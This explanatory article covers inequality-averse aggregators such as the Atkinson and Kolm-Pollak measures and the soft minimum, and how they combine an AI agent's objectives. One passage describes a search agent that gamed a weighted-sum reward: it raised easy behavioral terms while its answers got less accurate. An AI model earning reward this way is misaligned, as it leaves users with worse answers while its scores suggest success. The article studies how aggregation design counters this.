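# Inequality-averse welfare measures as a way to combine an AI agent's objectives

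## From a list of scores to one number

Inequality-averse welfare measures are formulas that judge a list of incomes, or levels of well-being, by the total and by how evenly people share it. Economists built them to compare societies and policies. The same formulas work wherever someone has to combine several numbers into one, as designers of AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions toward a goal) often do. An agent usually has several *objectives*, the things its designers score it on, such as safety or speed. It may also serve several *stakeholders*, the people or groups whose interests its choices affect. Each of the agent's options therefore has a list of scores, and the agent needs a way to rank the options.

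An *aggregator* is a function that turns a list of scores into one number, which is used to rank the options from highest to lowest. When each score measures one person's well-being, economists call the aggregator a *welfare function*.

### The weighted sum and compensation

Language model training usually combines scores with a weighted sum. In the standard setup, as described in *Meta-Aligner* (2026), separate reward models score each response for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The designer picks weights that add up to one, and the total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. According to *SAW* (2026), the prevailing practice is to keep the weights fixed throughout training.

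Suppose an agent must choose between two plans. Plan P scores 1 on safety and 5 on usefulness, and plan Q scores 2.5 on both. With equal weights, the weighted sum is the mean, which is 3 for P and 2.5 for Q, so P ranks higher. P's high usefulness makes up for its low safety, which is called *compensation*. A weighted sum allows compensation at a constant rate, however low the safety score is.

Changing the weights changes the rate. Q overtakes P once safety carries more than 0.625 of the weight, and at 0.7, P drops to 2.2. But at that weight, a plan with 0 on safety and 10 on usefulness scores 3, so Q loses again. If the options also include a plan with P's scores swapped, 5 on safety and 1 on usefulness, no weights will select Q, the balanced plan. The weighted sums of the two lopsided plans always add up to 6, so one of them is always at least 3, which beats Q.

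Compensation is often harmless or even desirable (a slightly slower answer that is much more accurate is a good exchange), but it goes wrong when one objective is much easier to raise than another. Verma (2026) reports such a case in *What Broke & Why*, from training a search agent, a language model that looks things up before it answers. The reward was a weighted sum of five signals: one for the correctness of the answer, one for grounding it in the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed searches. Around training step 500, the agent answered about 26.8 percent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50 and the share of right answers had fallen to about 19.9 percent. The agent was earning reward through the four behavioral terms, which were easier to raise than correctness. Verma's remedy was to multiply those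 four terms by a factor close to zero when the answer was wrong, so that they could no longer make up for the error. The evidence comes from one practitioner's runs, and when Verma later retested the sum without this factor, training declined but did not collapse.

The weighted sum may not be the only reason some objectives improve at the expense of others. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models to solve math problems accurately, concisely and clearly, and compared nine established ways of combining the objectives. With the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, every method that learned anything improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum did so. They argue that a small training step improves an objective when the responses that score well on it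 also tend to score well on the combined number. Easy objectives can dominate that number, leaving it with little or no correlation with a hard one. The choice of aggregator therefore matters, but it does not alone determine the result of training.

One can also rank options by their lowest score, so that a high score never compensates for a low one. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, motivates this rule by noting that a sum ranks (101, 0) above (50, 50). By the lowest score, Q beats P, 2.5 to 1. But this rule can also give absurd results. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, compares (0.01, 1) with (0.02, 0.02). The lowest score favors the second list, which gives up 0.98 on one entry to gain 0.01 on the other. Inequality-averse measures fall between the mean and the minimum.

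### The equally distributed equivalent

Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, argued that economists should object to unequal incomes because they reduce total welfare. If each extra unit of income adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, an equal division of a given total produces the most welfare. Dalton therefore defined inequality as the welfare attainable under equal division divided by the welfare actually attained. One of the formulas he tried takes welfare to be the logarithm of income, which gives a ratio of about 1.37 for P. Switching to a unit half the size doubles both scores and lowers the ratio to about 1.20, although the plan is unchanged. Dalton accepted this consequence and adopted it as a principle.

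Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, avoided it by converting welfare back into income before making comparisons. A list's *equally distributed equivalent* is the score that, if every entry had it, would make the list exactly as good as it actually is. This score depends on the welfare function chosen. If the function is the sum of logarithms, two lists of the same length are equally good when their entries have the same product. The entries of P multiply to 5, and so, to rounding, do those of (2.24, 2.24), so P's equally distributed equivalent is about 2.24. Q's scores are already equal, so its equivalent is 2.5, and Q ranks higher under this function.

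The choice between the plans now depends on whether P's equivalent is above or below 2.5. It is 3 if the aggregator is the mean and 1 if it is the minimum. The Atkinson, Kolm-Pollak and generalized Gini measures are three ways of setting it between those two values.

From the same number Atkinson obtained an index of inequality:

index = 1 − (equally distributed equivalent ÷ mean)

For P this is 1 − 2.24/3, or about 0.25. A quarter of P's total score could vanish without loss, provided the two objectives split the rest evenly. Doubling the scores leaves the index where it was. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, turns the formula around to recover the welfare function from the index:

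equally distributed equivalent = mean × (1 − index)

The right-hand side shows how large a rise in the mean offsets a given rise in inequality. If the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the mean must rise by about 7 percent to keep the product unchanged. Craig and Sher (2026), in *Tax Salience*, interpret the two factors as efficiency and equality. They prove that only this equality factor both equals 1 for every equal list and reproduces the chosen welfare function's ranking when multiplied by the mean. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm published the same idea before Atkinson, in 1969. Aaberge (2017) and sixteen co-authors recall that Atkinson learned of Kolm's work only after a journal had accepted his own article.

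### Why the index cannot be the goal

The index and the welfare function come from one calculation, and mixing them up is a serious mistake. Here are four lists under the sum of logarithms:

| Scores | Mean | Equally distributed equivalent | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: (1, 5) | 3 | 2.24 | 0.25 |
| Q: (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 2.5 | 2.45 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that minimized the index would choose (1, 1) over (2, 3), even though both scores are higher in the second list. It could also lower the index for P by cutting usefulness from 5 to 1 and leaving safety unchanged. Philosophers call this kind of complaint the levelling-down objection, and *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) connects it with the requirement that a welfare function rise when the scores rise.

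Other inequality indices share this problem with Atkinson's. Ogryczak shows that minimizing any typical inequality measure can conflict with improving the outcomes themselves. In his example, every measure of spread is zero for (0, 0) and positive for (2, 8), so minimizing spread favors (0, 0) even though (2, 8) is better on both scores. Adding the mean as a second goal does not fix this, because (0, 0) is still more equal and so remains a legitimate compromise despite its lower mean.

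Subtracting the inequality measure from the mean and maximizing the result does work, but only for measures that stay small enough. If the measure is the largest shortfall below the mean, the result is the lowest score, so (2, 8) gets 5 − 3 = 2 and (0, 0) gets 0. If the measure is the variance, (2, 8) gets 5 − 9 = −4, which ranks it below (0, 0). Ogryczak's theorem requires, among other things, that the measure never exceed the largest shortfall, and here the variance is 9 while the largest shortfall is 3.

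### Four axioms

Economists state what they want from a welfare function as axioms, conditions that its rankings must meet. Four of them recur throughout this subject.

A *Pareto improvement* raises at least one score and lowers none, as in the step from (1, 1) to (2, 3). *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) distinguishes a strong Pareto axiom, which counts every such step as better, from a weak one, which does so only when all the scores rise. The minimum satisfies only the weak axiom, since it ranks (1, 5) and (1, 6) equally. Endriss notes that the Pareto test never compares one entry's scores with another's. That makes the test hard to dispute but also rather limited. It can't rank P and Q, for example, because neither is a Pareto improvement on the other.

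*Anonymity* requires that swapping scores between entries not change a list's rank, so (1, 5) and (5, 1) rank equally. When the entries represent different people, this amounts to impartiality. A weighted sum with unequal weights violates anonymity. For example, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, (1, 5) comes to 2.2 and (5, 1) to 3.8.

According to the *Pigou-Dalton principle*, moving a fixed amount from a higher score to a lower one never makes things worse, as long as the gap between them ends up no larger than before. Moving 1 point in P gives (2, 4), and moving 2 gives (3, 3). The largest move the principle allows is 4 points, which gives (5, 1), the same scores as P in reverse order. Dalton stated this limit and noted that a transfer has the most effect when it equals half the difference. The mean satisfies the principle only because transfers don't change the total. It fails a stricter version,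 used by many writers, in which a transfer that reduces the gap must make things strictly better. Adler (2024) requires this in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, and so does *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), which lists the axiom for automated decisions about people.

Neither version ranks P against Q. The principle implies that (3, 3) is at least as good as P, but Q has a smaller total. Going from P to Q takes 2.5 points from usefulness and adds only 1.5 to safety, so 40 percent is lost. Adler uses such leaky transfers to distinguish welfare functions. Under a plain sum, any leak makes the outcome worse. A rule that compares the worst-off entries first ranks the outcome as better however large the leak, provided the higher score stays above the lower score's starting point. For functions in between, the largest acceptable leak depends on the *inequality aversion parameter*,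 which sets how much extra weight low scores get. Economists write it ε for the Atkinson measure and κ for Kolm-Pollak.

The fourth axiom, *separability*, requires that entries with the same score in two options not affect how those options rank. If (2, 4) beats (1, 4), then (2, 9) must beat (1, 9). The axiom is nearly trivial with two entries and becomes a real constraint only with three. Give P and Q the same score on a third objective, say speed, and rank them by a sum that counts the lowest score three times, the middle one twice and the highest once. If speed is 0, Q wins by 7.5 to 7. If speed is 10, P wins by 23 to 22.5. The ranking therefore depends on speed even though both plans have the same speed, which violates separability. Rank-weighted sums, which include the generalized Gini, behave this way. *Fair Influence Maximization* cites the standard result that the only functions satisfying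 separability, anonymity, the requirement that higher scores count as better, and one further condition are those that transform each score separately and add up the results.

### People and objectives

The arithmetic is the same whatever the entries stand for, but the case for using it depends on what they are. In Adler's framework, each entry is one person's lifetime well-being, and the framework works only if these numbers can be compared between people. Impartiality then has an obvious moral basis, and so does concern for the lowest entry, because somebody is living that life and does not benefit from another person's gain.

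Verma's five signals, by contrast, all describe one agent. A safety score of 1 does not by itself make anyone badly off; the harm falls on whoever has the accident. Anonymity would also make a plan with safety 1 and usefulness 5 exactly as good as one with safety 5 and usefulness 1, which few designers would accept. Ogryczak does state anonymity and the transfer principle for what he calls individual objective functions, but these measure the service that different users of a network receive, so fairness between his objectives is still largely fairness between people. Some cases are mixed. For example, a language model's harmlessness score is one of the model's objectives, but it also roughly represents people outside the conversation.

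An analogy that Dalton offered in passing may be a better starting point for a single agent with several objectives. A cultivator dislikes uneven rainfall across the districts of a large farming area because it reduces the crop. No district has a claim to its share of the rain, so the cultivator's dislike of inequality depends entirely on how crops respond to water. Likewise, an agent's designer would need reason to think that the first point of safety does more good than the fifth.

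## The Atkinson measure

The sum of logarithms, which put P's equally distributed equivalent at 2.24, belongs to a family of aggregators that Atkinson built around a single number, the inequality aversion parameter ε. For a list of n positive scores x₁ to xₙ and any ε of zero or more,

equally distributed equivalent = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε))

To compute the Atkinson measure, we raise every score to the power 1 − ε, take the average, and then undo the power to return to the original scale. Mathematicians call this a *power mean*. Machine learning papers usually write p for the exponent 1 − ε, so a lower p means more aversion to inequality.

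At ε = 0 the formula is the ordinary mean. At ε = 1 the outer exponent divides by zero, but as ε approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. Many writers call this mean *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems maximizes a product. As ε grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

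| ε | P: (1, 5) | Q: (2.5, 2.5) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | P |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 2.5 | P |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.5 | Q |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.5 | Q |
| 10 | 1.08 | 2.5 | Q |

P and Q tie at an ε of about 0.65. The mirror image of P, with 5 on safety and 1 on usefulness, has the same equivalent as P, so Q beats both when ε is higher. No weighted sum could rank Q above both.

National incomes show the same kind of reversal. *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017) puts mean income for 2015 at $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. At ε = 0.5 the equally distributed equivalents are $20,880 and $17,470, so the United States still leads. At ε = 1.5 Sweden leads, with $15,478 against $14,404, and at ε = 2 the figures are $14,102 for Sweden and $7,985 for the United States.

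### The leaky bucket

A small increase in a score x raises the sum behind the formula in proportion to x^(−ε), the score's marginal weight. In plan P, a small gain in safety counts five times as much as an equal gain in usefulness at ε = 1, and 25 times as much at ε = 2. Nash welfare (ε = 1) therefore behaves like a weighted sum with five sixths of the weight on safety near P, and like one with equal weights near Q. Under Nash welfare, equal percentage gains count equally, so raising safety from 1 to 1.1 does as much good as raising usefulness from 5 to 5.5.

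A thought experiment helps people choose ε. The economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from a rich family to poor ones in a leaky bucket, and asked how large a leak the reader would tolerate. Creedy notes that Atkinson's 1970 article had already used the idea to interpret ε. A small transfer is worth making if the share that arrives is at least

(lower score ÷ higher score)^ε

When the giver has twice as much as the receiver, at least 2^(−ε) of the transfer must arrive, which is half at ε = 1, a quarter at ε = 2 and an eighth at ε = 3. In plan P, where usefulness is five times safety, a fifth is enough at ε = 1. In Okun's example, one family earns $45,000 and four earn $5,000 each. He would have taxed the rich family $4,000 even if 60 percent of it were lost in the transfer, and Gaspar and colleagues calculate that this implies an ε of about 0.43.

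The rule holds only for small transfers, because the gap narrows as points move across. Going from P to Q delivers 60 percent of the points it takes from usefulness, more than the 45 percent the rule requires at ε = 0.5. The table still ranks P higher because only the first part of the move raises the equivalent. Taking 0.83 points from usefulness gives (1.5, 4.17), with an equivalent of 2.67, which is higher than P's. Any further transfer at the same rate lowers the equivalent, and by Q the loss exceeds the earlier gain.

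The leaky bucket can mislead anyone who uses it to choose ε. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, observe that ε = 2 sounds extreme when described as tolerating a 75 percent leak between a giver and someone half as rich. The same value follows from a principle many people find reasonable, which accepts a transfer if the giver loses the same percentage as the receiver gains. For example, such a transfer can change scores of 1 and 2 to 1.33 each, with half of the amount given leaking out. At ε = 2, the new scores tie with the old ones.

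Survey estimates of ε depend heavily on the method. Gaspar and colleagues describe a Finnish survey in which answers to leaky bucket questions implied a median ε below 0.5. When the same respondents chose among whole income distributions, the median was 3 or more. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite averages of 2.9 from a survey of students and 3.27 from a representative sample in Ontario. P ranks higher at the lowest of these values and Q ranks higher at all the others, so a designer can't simply take a figure from the income literature.

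### How far one score can fall

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose choosing ε by answering a different question. If two scores start equal and one rises without limit, how far can the other fall before the outcome is worse than the starting point?

Starting from Q, safety can fall all the way to zero at ε = 0.5, since a plan with 0 on safety and 10 on usefulness has an equivalent of exactly 2.5, the same as Q. At ε = 1 safety can't reach zero, but it can come arbitrarily close. For example, (0.1, 62.5) also ties with Q. Above 1, no amount of usefulness makes up for a safety score below the starting score multiplied by 2^(1/(1−ε)). This minimum is half the starting score, or 1.25, at ε = 2 and about 71 percent of the starting score at ε = 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that applied work on inequality often uses values of 0.5 and 1, and they consider it hard to defend taking everything from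 one person to enrich another.

Many scores have a maximum, which also limits how far another score can fall. If usefulness can't exceed 10, then at ε = 1 safety can't fall below 0.625 without making the plan worse than Q. The protection weakens as objectives are added. Against two rising scores, the protected share is 3^(1/(1−ε)), which is a third at ε = 2. Against nine, it is a tenth at the same ε. A designer who adds objectives while keeping ε fixed therefore lets safety fall further.

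### Why the formula is a power

Two axioms, separability and *scale invariance*, largely determine the form of the Atkinson measure. Scale invariance requires that multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leave the ranking unchanged.

With three or more scores, a separable ranking can be represented by a sum Σ f(xᵢ) if it is also anonymous and continuous (tiny changes in scores never cause jumps in the ranking) and higher scores count as better. If the ranking is also scale invariant, f can only be a power or the logarithm. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* cites this result as the Debreu-Gorman theorem.

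Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, gives a short derivation for the case where f is smooth. For small changes, the rate at which one can exchange a score x for a score y without making the list better or worse depends on f′(x)/f′(y), the ratio of their marginal weights. Scale invariance requires this ratio to stay the same when both scores are multiplied by any number t:

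f′(x)/f′(y) = f′(tx)/f′(ty)

Cross-multiplying, differentiating with respect to t and then setting t = 1 gives

x f″(x)/f′(x) = y f″(y)/f′(y)

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y. Since x and y can vary independently, both sides must equal a constant, which we call −ε. So f′(x) is proportional to x^(−ε), the marginal weight from the leaky bucket. Integrating gives x^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log x when ε = 1. The Pigou-Dalton principle rules out negative values of ε, which would give high scores more weight than low ones. The equally distributed equivalent is the score e for which f(e) equals the average of the f(xᵢ), and solving for e gives the power mean.

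Scale invariance is a stronger requirement than it may seem. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) takes up Amartya Sen's warning that the axiom doesn't distinguish a change of unit from a real change in how well off people are. In the paper's example, two people have well-being of (40, 70) under one policy and (50, 50) under another. Someone might prefer the first policy for its higher total. If everyone's well-being really fell by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), the same person might prefer the second policy, because the worst-off person under the first would now be in serious trouble. With an Atkinson aggregator, halving everyone's well-being can't change the ranking. The first policy ranks higher both before and after the fall at ε = 2, and the second does at ε = 3.

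A designer could easily want an agent to behave like that person, trading safety for usefulness while both are high but not below some danger level. No single ε produces this behavior. Morreau and Weymark solve this by letting the ranking depend on the measurement scale as well as the numbers, so that a threshold can keep its real meaning when the unit changes. They also note that the Atkinson family assumes that ratios of well-being can be compared between people. For an agent's objectives, this would mean that doubling safety can be compared with doubling usefulness.

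### Cousins's axioms

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, adapts these results to models that serve several groups of people. Each group has a non-negative score and a weight, and the weights add up to one. Five standard axioms (the ones above, with symmetry in place of anonymity) establish that the ranking comes from a weighted sum of powers or logarithms. Cousins adds two axioms. *Multiplicative linearity* requires that multiplying every score by a number multiply the aggregate by the same number, and *unit scale* requires that a list of ones have an aggregate of one. Together the seven axioms yield the weighted power mean,

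aggregate = (Σ wᵢ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The Pigou-Dalton principle then limits p to 1 or less, which means ε is zero or more. Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, later derived the same family from weaker axioms and identified stronger axioms that narrow the choice of p.

The two added axioms put the aggregate in the same units as the scores, without changing how any lists rank. It then makes sense to say that a group is below the aggregate. Cousins needs the shared units to state how much data a learner requires to get within a given error, because an error of 0.1 means something different for a sum of reciprocals than for a power mean.

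The weights are more useful to an agent's designer. Unlike anonymity, Cousins's symmetry axiom permits unequal weights, because it only requires that the aggregate stay the same when scores and weights are reordered together. Cousins intends the weights to represent group sizes, but they could equally represent priorities among objectives. With 0.7 of the weight on safety and p = 0, P scores 1.62, Q scores 2.5, and the mirror image of P scores 3.09. The designer can then use the weights to set which objective matters more, and ε to set how much a low score matters on any objective.

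### Malfare

Many scores measure something bad, such as errors or accidents. Cousins calls an aggregator for such scores a *malfare* function. The Pigou-Dalton principle has to be reversed for these scores, so that evening out harms never raises the aggregate. The result is a power mean with p of 1 or more, which gives extra weight to larger harms when p is above 1. Suppose one plan causes harms of 1 and 5 to two groups, and another causes 3.2 to each. The uneven plan is better by the ordinary mean (p = 1), which is 3 for the uneven plan and 3.2 for the even one. At p = 2 the even plan is better, because its aggregate is still 3.2 while the uneven plan's rises to 3.61.

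A seemingly simpler method, subtracting each harm from some large number and treating the result as a benefit, can rank plans differently depending on the number. Subtracting from 10 gives (9, 5) and (6.8, 6.8), and Nash welfare is higher for the even plan, 6.8 to 6.71. Subtracting from 100 gives (99, 95) and (96.8, 96.8), and Nash welfare is higher for the uneven plan, 96.98 to 96.8. Cousins shows that as the number grows, every power mean with a finite p eventually ranks plans as the plain mean does, so the aversion to inequality disappears. Some losses, such as squared error, have no upper limit, so no number is large enough to keep all the benefits positive.

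Cousins also trained classifiers to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, minimizing malfare across five racial groups. As p rose from 1 to 32, errors generally fell for the groups the classifier had served worst and rose for the white and Asian-Pacific Islander groups. The improvement mostly carried over to new data, but the classifiers overfitted the smallest groups, some with only about 400 people. A high p makes the result depend heavily on whichever group does worst, even when there is little data on that group. The same problem would arise for an agent if its designers measured its weakest objective least reliably.

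### Zeros and negative scores

A score of zero causes no difficulty when ε is below 1, but at ε = 1 or above the formula requires taking the logarithm of zero or dividing by zero. Cousins handles this by adding a small amount to every score and taking the limit as that amount goes to zero. The aggregate is then zero whenever any score is zero, so (0, 1) and (0, 100) tie. If an agent's current options all score zero on safety, the aggregate gives it no reason to prefer a useful plan to a useless one. Separability also fails, because P and Q tie when both have a speed score of zero, although Q wins when they share any positive speed score.

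Keeping the tiny amount fixed instead of letting it shrink to zero breaks the ties, but its size then affects other rankings. At ε = 1, adding 0.01 to every score gives (0, 100) a value of about 1.00 and (0.5, 0.5) a value of 0.51. Adding 0.0001 instead gives them values of 0.10 and 0.50, which reverses the order. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* concentrates on values of ε between 0 and 1, where these problems don't arise. Those are also the values at which a large enough gain in one score can justify reducing another to zero.

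Scores near zero are hard to work with even when none is exactly zero. Cousins gives the example of two groups, where one always scores 1 and the other scores 1 with some small probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 1 percent, Nash welfare is 0.1, but there is a 37 percent chance that 100 trials will include no successes and give an estimate of zero. Small weights make this worse. With a weight of 0.1 on the second group and a success probability of one in a million, Nash welfare is about 0.25, but it takes around a million trials to expect even one success. Malfare functions don't have this weakness, because an error in the scores never produces a larger error in the aggregate. In the later paper, Cousins finds that optimizing welfare takes only polynomially more data than optimizing malfare, except when p is close to 0 or some weight is tiny, where it takes exponentially more.

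The formula doesn't work for negative scores. Most powers of a negative number are undefined, and when they are defined, the results are absurd. At ε = 2, the formula gives (−1, 0.9) an equivalent of 18. A program that computes Nash welfare by multiplying two scores and taking the square root would give the same rank to (−1, −5) and (1, 5).

The obvious remedy is to add a constant that makes every score positive, but the ranking can depend on the constant. Suppose one plan has raw scores (−1, 3) and another has (0.5, 0.5). Adding 2 gives P = (1, 5) and Q = (2.5, 2.5), and at ε = 1 Q ranks higher, with 2.5 against 2.24. Adding 4 instead gives (3, 7) and (4.5, 4.5), and the first plan ranks higher, with 4.58 against 4.5.

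## The Kolm-Pollak measure

Adding a constant to remove negative scores would do no harm if the ranking didn't depend on the constant. The Kolm-Pollak measure, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and the American economist Robert Pollak, has this property. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, positive or negative, and an inequality aversion parameter κ above zero,

equally distributed equivalent = −(1/κ) ln((1/n) Σ e^(−κxᵢ))

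Each score x becomes e^(−κx), which is large for low scores and close to zero for high ones. We average these numbers, then take the logarithm and multiply by −1/κ to return to the original scale. For P at κ = 1, the safety score of 1 becomes 0.368 and the usefulness score of 5 becomes 0.007. Their average is 0.187, which gives an equivalent of 1.67. Q's equivalent is 2.5, so Q ranks higher.

| κ | P: (1, 5) | Q: (2.5, 2.5) | Ranked higher |
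|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.80 | 2.5 | P |
| 0.25 | 2.52 | 2.5 | P |
| 0.5 | 2.13 | 2.5 | Q |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.5 | Q |
| 10 | 1.07 | 2.5 | Q |

The two plans tie at a κ of about 0.26. The equivalent approaches the mean as κ approaches zero, and approaches the lowest score as κ grows.

The marginal weights now depend on the difference between the two scores instead of their ratio. In P, where the scores are 4 points apart, a small gain in safety counts e⁴ (about 55) times as much as an equal gain in usefulness when κ = 1. The factor would be the same for a plan with scores of 101 and 105, which are almost equal under the Atkinson measure.

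### Translation invariance

Adding 10 to both of P's scores multiplies each exponential by e^(−10κ), and the logarithm turns this factor back into 10, so P's equivalent rises by 10. If every option's scores rise by 10, so does every equivalent, and the ranking stays the same. This property, which holds for any number added to all scores, is the axiom of *translation invariance*.

Together with separability, the axiom determines the formula. Under the same further conditions as before, we can again represent the ranking by a sum Σ f(xᵢ), and Fine's argument for the Atkinson measure works with addition in place of multiplication. The rate of exchange between two scores x and y must stay the same when both rise by t:

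f′(x)/f′(y) = f′(x + t)/f′(y + t)

Cross-multiplying, differentiating with respect to t and setting t = 0 gives

f″(x)/f′(x) = f″(y)/f′(y)

Both sides must equal a constant, −κ, so f′(x) is proportional to e^(−κx). Integrating gives f(x) = −e^(−κx), up to constants, or f(x) = x when κ = 0. The Pigou-Dalton principle rules out negative values of κ.

*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) traces such results to *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1982). Without separability, translation invariance allows a much larger class of functions, including the generalized Gini.

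*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same exponential from a different axiom. The paper compares societies by the income prospects of groups with different family backgrounds. Its axiom requires that if every group's prospects in two societies are mixed with the same lottery, the choice of lottery does not affect how the societies rank. A common lottery adds the same expected utility to every group, so the axiom is translation invariance in another form.

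Whether translation invariance is desirable depends on what zero means. Kolm defended it with the example of French trade unionists, who felt that equal percentage raises increased inequality among workers. Subramanian (2014), in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, objects that it makes (1 million, 2 million) exactly as unequal as (0, 1 million), although both people in the first pair are millionaires and one person in the second has nothing. The same thing can happen with an agent's scores. At κ = 0.2, P beats Q by 2.61 to 2.5. Subtracting 1 from every score changes P to (0, 4) and Q to (1.5, 1.5), and P still wins with a safety score of zero. This is a serious fault if zero safety means disaster, but it doesn't matter if zero is an arbitrary point on the scale.

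### Negative scores and harms

The exponential is defined for every number, so negative scores need no special treatment. The Atkinson measure's ranking of the raw scores (−1, 3) and (0.5, 0.5) depended on the constant added. At κ = 1, the Kolm-Pollak measure gives them equivalents of −0.33 and 0.5, so the second plan is ahead by 0.83. Adding 2 or 4 to every score doesn't change that difference.

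For harms, we reverse the sign of κ, so that the equivalent lies above the mean and large harms get extra weight. At κ = −1, harms of 1 and 5 are as bad as two harms of 4.33, so a plan with two harms of 3.2 is better. Subtracting the harms from 10 or from 100 and using κ = 1 gives the same ranking, with the same gap between the plans. Power means can rank plans differently after such a subtraction, which is why Cousins needed separate welfare and malfare functions.

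*A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) calls this consistency the mirror property. The paper uses the Kolm-Pollak measure to choose sites for supermarkets and polling places, where the harm is the distance people must travel. The logarithm and the constant factors don't affect which sites are best, so the paper drops them and minimizes a plain sum of exponentials. Standard software can then handle problems as large as New York City's, with over 200 million yes-or-no variables.

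### Mean minus variance

When κ or the spread of the scores is small, the Kolm-Pollak measure nearly reduces to a simpler formula. Let m be the mean and dᵢ = xᵢ − m each score's deviation from it. By translation invariance, the equivalent is

m − (1/κ) ln((1/n) Σ e^(−κdᵢ))

For small κd, e^(−κd) is approximately 1 − κd + κ²d²/2. The deviations average to zero and their squares average to the variance, so the average of the exponentials is about 1 + κ²·variance/2. The logarithm of 1 plus a small number is about that number, which gives

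equally distributed equivalent ≈ mean − (κ/2) × variance

P has a variance of 4. At κ = 0.1 the approximation gives 2.8, which is correct to two decimals, but at κ = 1 it gives 1, while the exact value is 1.67. At κ = 2 the approximation becomes the mean minus the variance, the rule that ranked (2, 8) below (0, 0) in Ogryczak's setting. The exact formula gives (2, 8) an equivalent of 2.35 at κ = 2 and correctly ranks it above (0, 0).

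The approximation also ignores whether the spread comes from a high score or a low one. The lists (1, 1, 4) and (0, 3, 3) have the same mean and variance, so the approximation gives both a value of 1 at κ = 1. Their exact equivalents are 1.38 and 1.00, and the second is lower because its list has the lower minimum.

Wienand and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between mean and spread by comparing Americans born in the 1950s and the 1960s, scoring each group by its expected log income given its parents' income. The two cohorts have almost the same average, but a 10 percent difference in parents' income was associated with a difference of about 2.6 percent in children's income for the earlier cohort and 3.8 percent for the later one. The 1960s cohort ranks higher when aversion to inequality is low, but the ranking reverses when aversion is high.

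### The limit on compensation

However high the other scores are, the equivalent can exceed the lowest score by only a fixed amount. The exponentials are all positive, so their sum is at least as large as the term for the lowest score, and their average is at least (1/n)e^(−κ·lowest). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/κ reverses the inequality:

equally distributed equivalent ≤ lowest score + ln(n)/κ

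With two objectives and κ = 1, the limit is 0.69 above the lowest score. Raising P's usefulness from 5 to 5 million would only increase its equivalent from 1.67 to 1.69. No plan with a safety score of 1 can beat Q at this κ. At κ = 0.4, such a plan could beat Q if its usefulness exceeded about 6.8, but above a κ of about 0.46, no level of usefulness is enough.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano's question about how far one score can fall also gives a way to choose κ. When two scores start equal, a gain in one can offset a loss of at most ln(2)/κ points in the other. A designer who would never give up more than L points of safety for any gain in usefulness should therefore set κ to ln(2)/L, or 0.69 for a limit of one point. If nine other objectives rise instead of one, the acceptable loss grows to ln(10)/κ, or 3.3 points at that κ, so adding objectives weakens the protection here too.

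Near this limit, an agent is almost indifferent between plans that have the same lowest score, even if one is far more useful. The plan (1, 500) always scores higher than (1, 50), but at κ = 1 the difference is too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic, so a program will give them equal scores.

### The soft minimum

Engineers use almost the same formula under the name *soft minimum*. In *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (2026), it combines several safety constraints into one smooth function:

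soft minimum = −(1/κ) ln Σ e^(−κxᵢ)

The soft minimum differs from the Kolm-Pollak measure only in that it sums the exponentials instead of averaging them, which lowers the result by ln(n)/κ. The two therefore rank options the same way, as long as every option has the same number of scores.

The difference matters when someone uses the result to check whether every constraint holds. Suppose a constraint holds when its score is at least zero, and the combined score must also be at least zero to pass. The scores (−0.5, 5) break one constraint. At κ = 1, their soft minimum is −0.50, which fails, but their Kolm-Pollak equivalent is 0.19, which passes. The soft minimum never exceeds the lowest score, so a positive soft minimum guarantees that every constraint holds.

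The formula is smooth, so it suits training by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps. *Accelerated Relax-and-Round for Concave Coverage Problems* (2026) gives the gradient as a weighted average of the gradients of the separate scores, with weights proportional to e^(−κxᵢ). At κ = 1, the weights in P are 98 percent on safety and 2 percent on usefulness, and in Q they are equal. Training therefore concentrates on whichever objective has the lower score, without the designer having to adjust the weights. A larger κ brings the result closer to the minimum score but makes the weights switch more abruptly when two scores are close.

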